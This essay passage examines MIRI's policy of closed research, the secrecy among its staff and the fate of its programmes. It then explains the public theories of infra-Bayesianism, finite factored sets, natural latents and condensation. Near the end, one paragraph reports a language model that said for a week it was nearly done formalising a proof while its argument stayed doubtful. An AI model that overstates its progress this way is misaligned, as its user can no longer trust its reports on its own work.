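To support his case, Soares compared MIRI's research at the time to Michael Faraday's journal. Faraday discovered a wide range of electrical and magnetic phenomena, but he could convey the intuition that guided him only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed that intuition in a few equations. Soares argued that most practical scientists could sensibly ignore the journal and wait for Maxwell, and that Faraday did not need to promote it. He added that solitary or isolated people had often done the early work in a science, perhaps because they could develop a new way of describing things without constantly translating it into everyone else's terms.

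But in Soares's own account, Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work. The notes were indispensable to him, even though most scientists had little use for them. Under MIRI's policy, someone in Maxwell's position would have had to join MIRI or persuade it to share its notes, and would first have needed a reason to think they were worth requesting. Soares did invite outside researchers with similar interests to get in touch. His example is a good argument against spending much time on promotion, but it gives little support for withholding notes from people who might understand them.

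His other example was Archimedes, who used intuition to do useful work in calculus thousands of years before people could easily teach it. Soares wanted to show that good intuitions can come long before a formal theory. The example also shows that an idea can go undeveloped for a long time if nobody else is able to build on it.

Soares's remark about isolation concerned working alone rather than MIRI's policy of closed research. If he was right, researchers need time away from other people's opinions, which they can have without any rule about sharing their results. A few famous successes also don't show how often isolation helps.

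### Secrecy between colleagues

Soares's argument assumed that researchers would share ideas freely inside MIRI. But Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, says in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that MIRI became very secretive after its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. Many of her colleagues had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She and other researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

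This arrangement could work well when two projects were obviously related, but it relied on an executive noticing the relation. In February 2016, Garrabrant told everyone at the office about his betting criterion, and Taylor saw that it needed an idea from reflective oracles, which had been developed for a different purpose. Under the later rule, an executive would have had to spot the connection first, or Garrabrant would have had to find the idea himself.

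Taylor left before Soares explained the policy, so the rule may have been temporary or may have covered only some projects. In Kwa's dialogue, one of the hosts mentioned similar complaints from former MIRI employees, who had found it hard to build one part of a project without knowing what it was for. Kwa had heard the same. These accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that others besides Taylor found that secrecy made it harder for colleagues to work together.

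### Advice to outside groups

In March 2019, Demski posted MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* (MIRI, 2019) on LessWrong, signed by the whole research team. MIRI wrote it for MIRIx groups like the one that Garrabrant and Demski had started in Los Angeles. The team asks readers to imagine moving a solid iron cube one metre on each side. The cube weighs about 16,000 pounds, so 150 people would be strong enough to lift it, but only about ten can fit around it. MIRI hoped that outside groups would find new approaches to alignment, like new places to grip the cube, and it did not want to become the authority on how to think about the subject.

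The team recommended starting with one or two partners. They had found that even in larger groups, conversations went better when only two people did most of the talking at a time. One, the "transmitter," tries to convey an idea, however rough, and the other, the "receiver," tries to understand it. The receiver restates the idea in different words, writes it down as formally as possible, and asks questions that distinguish between at least two interpretations. At first the receiver assumes the idea contains something interesting, even if it has a fatal flaw as stated. Once there is a clear proposal, the receiver tries to break it. Anyone else in the room watches for misunderstandings and does less than a tenth of the talking.

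Like Soares, the team believed that people have trouble developing an idea while they worry about how others will judge it. Soares wanted to limit who would hear the idea, whereas the team wanted listeners to hold back criticism until the idea was clear. A group can follow the guide's advice without giving up outside feedback, but the advice doesn't address the worry that the idea itself might be dangerous. The team also told groups to write up any interesting result properly because writing often improves the writer's own understanding, while Soares, in his post, mostly treats exposition as time taken from research.

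The guide's examples of rules that groups might adopt include keeping discussions confidential unless otherwise stated, so it was not an argument for openness in general.

### What happened to the programme

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the new directions but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory behind it was wrong. The project had also moved too slowly, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive. He still had some hope in the theory. A few researchers stayed to try to rescue the work, while others moved to different projects or left.

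Soares did not mention privacy as a possible cause, though it could have been part of how MIRI carried out the project. At least one of the drawbacks he had predicted seems to have been manageable, since MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser.

In the same update, MIRI credited living together with speeding up research. During the pandemic, many of the staff moved to quieter, more rural areas, where they lived and worked in groups. They felt that they got feedback sooner and changed direction more readily, and MIRI described leaving the 2017 directions as the biggest of these changes. MIRI also said that small research retreats seemed to produce unusually productive conversations, and suggested that this was partly because retreats are novel and short. This weakens Soares's evidence from closed retreats, since being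 on a retreat, rather than the promise of secrecy, may have helped people think more freely.

The programme had one reported by-product that outsiders could in principle have checked. In his 2018 post, Soares said that while working mainly on the new directions he had "stumbled across" a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, the problem of how an agent can approve successors that reason as well as it does. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", adding that he wasn't spending much time on papers. It had not appeared by late 2019, and MIRI lists no paper on tiling for 2020 to 2024. In November 2024 Demski gave an overview of the subject in *Seeking Collaborators*. He mentioned a limited result for agents based on logical induction but not Soares's solution, and said that many results and ideas remained unpublished.

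Soares therefore probably never published the solution. The solution may also matter less than it once did, since Demski had lost interest in versions of the problem that rely on Löb's theorem and preferred to work with probabilities. He knew of nobody else still working on tiling. The solution might be correct, but nobody outside MIRI can tell. Four capable people had worked on MIRI's 2013 draft on probabilistic reflection, yet when MIRI shared it, readers found that the main theorem was trivial as written.

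An entirely public programme might also have failed, so the failure can't simply be attributed to privacy. Before 2017, MIRI's researchers had mostly proved theorems about idealised reasoners. The new programme was, as MIRI later put it, "engineering-heavy", and needed different people. It was also far more ambitious, since replacing gradient descent is a much larger task than finding a theory of logical uncertainty.

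Comparing the programme with MIRI's public work from the same years does not help much either. In 2020 MIRI singled out Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and the infra-Bayesianism of Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel as especially interesting public work. But different people developed these theories, on different problems. MIRI also warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole, most of which it still did not disclose. Outsiders cannot count the unpublished results or judge their quality. The criticism MIRI missed by not publishing is even harder to assess, because the people who might have offered it never saw the work.

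### A small team in 2022 and 2023

Kwa joined MIRI in September 2022 to work with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and three others joined later. Their first topic was the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's abilities may carry over to new situations when its alignment does not. They then studied idealised forms of goal-directed thought. Kwa says they usually examined a problem, found that they couldn't solve it or that it was not what they wanted, and dropped it after a few days to several months. Soares met with them for about four hours a day, one week in every six. In March 2023 Kwa went part-time, frustrated by the lack of concrete problems.

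Soares did not tell the team most of his detailed ideas about how minds work, because he thought these were too close to insights that could make AI more powerful. The team needed his approval to repeat anything he did tell them. They could share their own ideas freely, but the project's purpose was to learn to think like Soares, so it was hard to tell which ideas were their own. Before telling an outsider anything, they would have needed to discuss at length where each part of it came from. Kwa says this strongly discouraged them from sharing.

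Shortly before the dialogue, the team talked to Buck (apparently Buck Shlegeris), who had helped MIRI with recruitment in 2018. He pointed out so many problems with their research and their reasons for doing it that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to remain. Kwa had also hoped that Soares understood dangers the rest of the field was neglecting, but another group, ARC, turned out to be thinking about them already.

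Kwa concluded that the team should have shared more. Soares wanted to keep early ideas private until they were clear enough to be worth explaining. Kwa would have worked in public until the results became impressive and then gone private, because he thought a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once. According to Kwa, people at MIRI worried that Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking could itself be dangerous if it spread through other alignment researchers to companies such as OpenAI. He thought there was too little evidence for this. The team had spent a year trying to absorb that way of thinking without producing anything impressive, which makes it less likely that a few conversations would have given OpenAI much of an advantage.

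Other members of the team saw the year differently. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, said the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, but that he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life. He thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable and that turning vague confusions into concrete problems was a large part of what they were there to learn. Hebbar was still excited about a direction he had started in June, which he said he would not have found without Soares. Barnett, whose opinion was between Kwa's and Gillen's, thought the team had lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising, and that clearer instructions would have prevented this.

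As an example of the work, Gillen described trying to make a simple model of an agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal meant. He represented the beliefs as a network of linked variables, so that the agent could replace one part with a more detailed version and leave the rest alone. Barnett noticed that this agent apparently could not plan to gather evidence. Trying to fix this, they found that the agent had to model its own future planning, which led them back to the questions behind MIRI's earlier work on self-trust and logical induction. Gillen said he gained much more respect for that work, but he did not think the example had produced anything new to other people.

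Hebbar thought a problem that nobody has formalised depends on a particular intuition, so one person may understand it well enough to make progress without being able to explain it to anyone else. This applies to any early research, and it somewhat supports Soares's view that sharing half-formed ideas achieves little. It also means that colleagues in the same closed group may be unable to check the work.

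Soares read only parts of the dialogue, and replied that he had never been eager to mentor the team. When Hebbar asked for his help, he agreed to fund the project but was reluctant to give it much time. They settled on occasional meetings, which he called a "sad/grudging shot". Kwa agreed that the team lacked research experience, and doubted that they would have done better without Soares. With so little experience and supervision, they might well have got stuck on such a difficult subject even if they had published everything. Privacy had a clearer effect on how long they took to learn what an informed outsider thought of their work.

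### The end of the team at MIRI

In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of its agent-foundations team would leave at the end of the month, because rapid progress in AI had made Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubtful that such work could produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or making it independent while still handling its finances. In the comments on the newsletter (MIRI, 2024), someone from MIRI said that its leaders had too little hope in the team's research to keep supporting it, but personally thought the research did more good than harm. Supporters set up AFFINE to raise money for several of the former members. AFFINE received only small grants, so the researchers mostly had to apply for funding separately.

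## Theories by individuals and pairs since 2019

While MIRI kept most of its research private, a few people at or near the institute developed theories in public, alone or in pairs. In August 2020, Kosoy and Appel posted infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to act in a world too complicated to model. Garrabrant followed in May 2021 with finite factored sets, a theory of time and causation. Wentworth and David Lorell then developed natural latents, and Sam Eisenstat developed condensation. Both are theories of when two minds that study the same world will arrive at the same concepts.

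### Planning for the worst case

Bayesian reasoning usually requires an agent to have a hypothesis about its world that is exactly true, but an agent like Emmy in *Embedded Agency* is too small to hold one. Kosoy addressed this by allowing hypotheses that leave parts of the world undescribed.

She explained the idea on AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan's podcast of interviews with AI safety researchers. One example is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the rest follow no pattern that any program could find. A Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution, so it has to assign probabilities to the unpredictable bits too. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members. Here it would be the set of all distributions in which every second bit is certainly 0. The agent has a prior over such sets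 and can learn that this one fits without forming any view about the other bits.

To make a decision, the agent assumes the worst. If C is its set of distributions, it chooses the policy π with the highest value of

min E_P(U | π)

where the minimum is over every P in C, and E_P(U | π) is the utility it expects from following π if P is correct.

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel) and Vanessa use an example to show why this rule alone is not enough. An agent watches a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". One of two reward rules applies, and the agent has no idea how likely each is.

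| Rule | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 for "heads", 0 for "tails" | 0 for "heads", 1 for "tails" |
| Reverse heads | 0 for "heads", 1 for "tails" | 0.5 for either answer |

If the agent always says "tails", it averages 0.5 under Copy and 0.75 under Reverse heads, so it averages at least 0.5 either way. If it says what the coin shows, it averages 1 under Copy but only 0.25 under Reverse heads. Before the toss, its best plan is therefore to always say "tails".

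If the coin lands heads and the agent forgets what would have happened on tails, each answer is worth 1 under one rule and 0 under the other. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan. Appel and Kosoy solve this by having the agent remember what it stood to gain on tails, which was 0.5 under Copy and 0.25 under Reverse heads. When the payoffs on heads are multiplied by the 0.5 probability of heads and these amounts are added, "heads" is worth 1 or 0.25 and "tails" is worth 0.5 or 0.75, so the agent says "tails" as planned. Their full theory therefore attaches an extra number to each distribution in the set and lets the distribution's total probability fall below 1 as the agent rules out possibilities.

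The same theory handles many puzzles about predictors, including Nesov's coin-toss puzzle. The agent's hypothesis allows the predictor to predict anything, but gives the agent an infinite reward if a prediction turns out wrong. An infinite reward is never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor will be right, and pays the $100. No observation contradicts the hypothesis, because the predictor is reliable.

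Kosoy introduced this "Nirvana trick" as an ad hoc device. She and Appel later noticed that they could treat a wrong prediction as an impossible event, represented by an empty set of distributions. The minimum over an empty set is infinity, so the infinite reward follows from the definitions. The trick fails in some puzzles where the predictor acts on what the agent would do in a situation that then never arises, because the prediction is never tested. Kosoy knew two ways around this and thought both were a little hacky.

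### Kosoy's ideas and Appel's proofs

The project began when Appel became interested in Kosoy's scattered posts on "incomplete models" and planned to collect them into one short post. When the two of them went through the details, the mathematics didn't really work. Kosoy then found a more general theory that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and the short post became a long sequence that took them five months.

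Kosoy and Appel are unusually specific about credit. Kosoy originated almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel filled in the proof sketches and typed everything up. They add that the sequence would not exist without both of them. This seems right, since Appel wanted to explain the old theory, and that led them to discover it was broken. Alex Mennen read drafts and made them much easier to follow, and two other people helped with editing.

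Kosoy thought she had probably only vaguely heard of imprecise probability, the established field that uses sets of distributions, when she had the idea. According to AXRP's fourteenth episode (2022), the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described an equivalent way of updating. Like Garrabrant and Taylor with defensive forecasting, she and Appel had partly rediscovered something that specialists knew. She regarded the connection to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, as their main contribution.

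In the same episode, Kosoy said that she looks for the strongest simplifying assumptions that still leave something non-trivial to prove, proves it, and then tries to remove the assumptions one at a time. If the mathematics leads to a conclusion that makes no sense for the original problem, she changes the model. She also said that playing with the mathematics sometimes leads to a better way to think about the informal problem. She can do much of this work without a partner.

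Readers struggled with the sequence. adamShimi, another forum member, found it very dense and wrote a more accessible account. In early 2023 someone posted a mostly critical review, and someone else offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. Appel and Kosoy now refer newcomers to an introduction by Brittany Gelb instead of their own, because the notation in theirs is obsolete.

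Work on the theory has since moved closer to academic research. Kosoy is now a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel, and says her doctoral research and her alignment research are the same. In April 2025 she announced a paper that applies infra-Bayesianism to decision-estimation theory, a branch of the mathematics of learning from rewards.

### Four possibilities as two bits

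Garrabrant developed finite factored sets because he was dissatisfied with his previous theory, Cartesian frames. A Cartesian frame is a function that takes an agent's choice and the state of its environment and returns a state of the world. By the time he finished that work in 2020, he felt he had taken too much for granted by assuming that the function's input was a pair of things that could vary independently. He wanted to know what made the input divide in this way.

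His answer, which he presented in the talk *Finite Factored Sets* in May 2021, starts with a plain set of possibilities. Suppose an object has a number, 0 or 1, and a colour, blue or green, which makes four possibilities. A partition divides them into groups, and one can think of it as a question, such as "What is the number?" A factorisation is a collection of partitions, each with at least two groups, such that every way of choosing one group from each partition leaves exactly one possibility.

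Number and colour form a factorisation because each combination of answers identifies one object. An object is "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and pairing grueness with either number or colour also gives a factorisation. The single question "Which of the four is it?" counts as one too, so a set of four objects has four factorisations. A set of six objects has 61 factorisations.

Garrabrant's theory offers a statistical way to choose between colour and grueness. If 80% of the 0s and 80% of the 1s are blue, then 20% of the 0s are grue, compared with 80% of the 1s, so number and grueness are correlated. Number and colour are independent, which suggests that they are the basic properties and that grueness is built from them.

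The theory then derives an order in time from this. The "history" of a question is the smallest set of basic factors needed to answer it. The history of the number contains only the number, while the history of grueness contains both number and colour. One question comes before another if its history is only part of the other's, so the number comes before grueness. This assumes that the independence of number and colour is not a coincidence.

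Judea Pearl's methods for inferring causes from statistics start with a given list of variables. If the list contained only number and grueness, the methods would reveal a correlation between the two but not which came first. Garrabrant can infer the order because he also considers variables that are not on the list.

Garrabrant cared about this because a loop appears when an agent thinks ahead. The agent's model of what will happen affects its choice, its choice affects what happens, and its model is supposed to match what happens. He suspected that such loops come from confusing a variable with a less detailed version of itself. In his theory, a less detailed description never comes later than a more detailed one, since answering a vaguer question can't require more factors. He therefore hoped to place the agent's rough forecast before the choice and the detailed outcome after it.

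### A year of thinking alone

In June 2021, in AXRP's ninth episode, Filan asked Garrabrant what had helped his research most. Garrabrant, who had mostly thought by himself for the past year, answered that "isolation has been pretty good actually". He felt that he had previously mistakenly averaged his own sense of what to think about with the views of people around him. He said that colleagues' feedback keeps a person grounded, but that ideas can also flow less freely around them.

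He said only that isolation had felt good for that year, and that he might want to go back to something else. He wasn't completely isolated, since he also described his research as often involving conversations about formalisms and "weird philosophy". At other times he wrote in Overleaf, an online editor for mathematical documents, and got ideas from writing.

Garrabrant said that Demski took logical induction more seriously than anyone else and was building on it. His own objection was that the theory depended on a notion of time, and he did not yet know what time was. He might not have returned to that question if he had wanted to agree with Demski, his closest colleague, about what to work on, especially since he had helped invent logical induction.

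To check whether the idea was new, he counted the factorisations of sets of each size and looked for the resulting sequence in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which had about 300,000 entries. To his surprise, it wasn't there. He said he valued an objective test because he was not very scholarly and found it hard to work out what other people had already done. The result is good evidence that nobody had paid much attention to counting factorisations, but someone could have had a similar idea about time or causation without counting anything.

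The result also influenced how he presented the theory. He had worked out much of it in category theory, a more abstract branch of mathematics, but he kept changing the definitions and did not finish. The version with sets required almost no background, and he could point to the missing sequence as a reason to take an interest.

Garrabrant wrote on his slides, for people who knew his work, that he found the subject about as exciting as logical induction. Listeners discussed the talk in a text chat and a shared document while he gave it, and a later transcript, also called *Finite Factored Sets*, includes their comments. One listener asked whether the basis of the mathematics might fit reality poorly.

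Garrabrant thought the basic definitions were probably right and hoped that others would extend them. He had restricted the theory to finite sets and suggested, among other things, working out the infinite case, which he thought might have applications in physics. Matthias Mayer worked on the infinite case, posting a counterexample for a class of infinite spaces in October 2023 and a version of Garrabrant's main theorem for them the next month. A paper on the theory of independence followed in July 2025.

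### What two observations have in common

In AXRP's fifteenth episode (2022), Wentworth described a plan to understand agency through "natural abstractions", concepts that many different minds would find useful. He and Lorell then spent about a year reducing his earlier results and examples to a simpler theory, natural latents. In *Natural Latents: The Math*, they wrote that the theory could handle approximations, filling a major gap in the earlier work.

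A latent variable is something a person postulates to explain what they observe. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* has an example in which someone draws random green and purple lines, copies only the green ones, and sends the copy to a friend. The friend adds new purple lines at random. The green lines are a natural latent of the two finished pictures because they meet two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know the green lines, neither picture tells you anything more about the other.
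- Redundancy: you can work out the green lines from either picture alone.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use these conditions to explain when one person can translate another's concepts. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation, but they may have chosen different ones. If Alice's also satisfies redundancy, Bob's latent determines hers. In the exact case, the argument is short:

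1. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals f(X₁) and also g(X₂), for some functions f and g.
2. Once we know Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too.
3. But f(X₁) and g(X₂) are always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies.
4. So once we know Bob's latent, Alice's has only one possible value.

Redundancy is also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might choose. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since the two observations are trivially independent given either one. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from either observation alone.

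The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into observations. Many pairs of observations also have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell point out that an exact natural latent exists only if the observations are independent apart from some fixed constraint between them, such as the requirement that both pictures contain the same green lines.

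Most interesting cases are approximate. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. If she starts out thinking every bias is equally likely, the two batches will usually have the same majority, heads or tails. After she sees one batch, her average uncertainty about the other's majority is only about 0.06 bits, and most of that comes from coins that are nearly fair. The majority is therefore approximately redundant.

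No batch reveals the exact bias completely, but either batch gives Carol nearly as much information about it as both together. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "stochastic" if it satisfies only this weaker form of redundancy, and "deterministic" if each observation nearly fixes its value.

### A bounty and a refuted proof

Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that they could always use deterministic latents. They conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with an error of comparable size. Their first paper on the subject, for the proceedings of the ILIAD conference, used the stochastic kind. In the March 2025 version, they wrote that Alice could "faithfully express" her latents in terms of Bob's, which they changed in the September version to say that her latents are a function of his. In *Natural Latents*, the forum post of the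 September version, they called the earlier paper "mediocre" because it needed an ugly and confusing caveat throughout.

They offered a $500 bounty for a proof and said that an error two or three times the original would be fine. They then spent most of the next four months working on the problem themselves, and announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, they argued for a related theorem. If a latent is replaced with a new value drawn at random using only one of the observations, they said, the new latent will still be approximately redundant, and they gave a bound on the error.

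Lorell (2025) credits Jeremy Gillen, formerly of Soares's team at MIRI, and Alfred Harwood with showing in mid-October, about six weeks after publication, that the theorem was wrong. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the longer proof either, so they added corrections to both it and the September paper. The results about Alice and Bob did not depend on the theorem, but Wentworth and Lorell could no longer claim that using deterministic latents lost no generality.

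Lorell posted a partial replacement on 31 October. The failed theorem had measured errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The new theorem used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds one bit, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence can be infinite. With this measure, Lorell proved that resampling approximately preserves both redundancy and mediation.

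A new proof of the full conjecture appeared about a year after the original announcement. One reader preferred a version that would control the redundancy error separately, rather than the sum of the errors, and another planned to study the proof closely once someone had reduced the constant.

Wentworth and Lorell generally write as "we", so their papers don't show which of them had the central ideas or what either would have done alone. The failed theorem shows one limit of working in pairs. Both had spent months on the problem and missed a mistake that two outsiders found soon after the theorem became public.

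### Asking language models

People working on the bounty problem also used language models, with mixed results. One participant constructed an example from a few random bits and considered three obvious deterministic latents for it. Each had an error more than five times that of the stochastic latent. This suggested that a factor as small as two or three might not be achievable, though it did not refute the conjecture. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4 independently agreed on the figures, and the participant posted them without checking them in detail. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, and the figures are correct.

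In the discussion of the 2026 proof, someone described a less successful attempt, apparently with a language model that had produced its own argument. The person did not trust the argument and pushed the model to formalise it. For a week the model kept reporting that it needed only a couple more sessions. It found and fixed flaws in its work dozens of times. The person eventually gave up because they could not tell how much of the argument was real. Neither person describes using a model to come up with the theory's definitions or choose its problems.

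### Notebooks with tags

Eisenstat, who had worked with Garrabrant and Demski at MIRI, approached concepts by asking how to organise information for later use. Demski (2025) explains the theory in *Condensation* using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerk has a library of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and has to fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to minimise the amount of text the clerk fetches.

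For example, suppose the green lines in each of the two pictures take ten pages to describe, and the purple lines also take ten. A visitor may ask about the first picture, the second, or both.

| Library | First picture | Second picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One big notebook | 30 pages | 30 pages | 30 pages |
| One notebook per picture | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Green lines separate, plus one notebook for each set of purple lines | 20 | 20 | 30 |

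Ordinary data compression is judged only by the length of the whole record, and by that measure the third library is no better than the first. Under Eisenstat's scoring, the third library is best because it does as well as possible for every request. He calls such a library a perfect condensation. The third library also contains the concept that a person would probably use, the lines that the pictures share. Eisenstat proved that any two approximately perfect condensations of the same data approximately correspond, so two people who each organise the data well can translate between their concepts.

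But a perfect condensation may not exist. For example, the three questions might be how each of two fair coins landed and whether they match. Each answer contains one bit, and any two answers determine the third, so two bits are enough for all three. For the clerk to fetch one bit for any single question and two for any pair, each pair would need a shared one-bit notebook, and all three questions would need to share a notebook containing minus one bit, which is impossible.

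Demski had independently wanted a theory of "universal data-structures", and thought Eisenstat's work was the first real progress he had seen towards one. His post mainly explains condensation, but it also criticises the theory for ignoring how much computation the clerk has to do. The rule that the clerk must fetch every tagged notebook also seemed artificial to him. Without it, one could compress each answer separately and fetch only the ones requested, and the shared concepts would disappear. Demski suggested also penalising the use of storage space, because separate answers repeat the same information and so take up more room.

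In the comments, a reader noticed a small defect in the definitions. A variable that never changes adds no information to a model, but the formal definition doesn't count the models with and without it as equivalent. The reader suggested excluding such variables. Another reader thought the notebooks sounded extremely similar to a version of natural latents that uses computer programs instead of probabilities. One difference is that natural latents leave out details found in only one place, like each picture's purple lines, while condensation keeps track of them.

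Demski wrote a follow-up in January 2026 after further conversations with Eisenstat, and others posted introductions in March and April. Eisenstat has given no comparable account of how he found the theory or how long it took him. According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory relies too much on there being one correct way to represent the world, and he wanted to explain how minds can share concepts without assuming that. Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation does not yet reflect this view, because it too gives conditions under which one set of concepts is correct.
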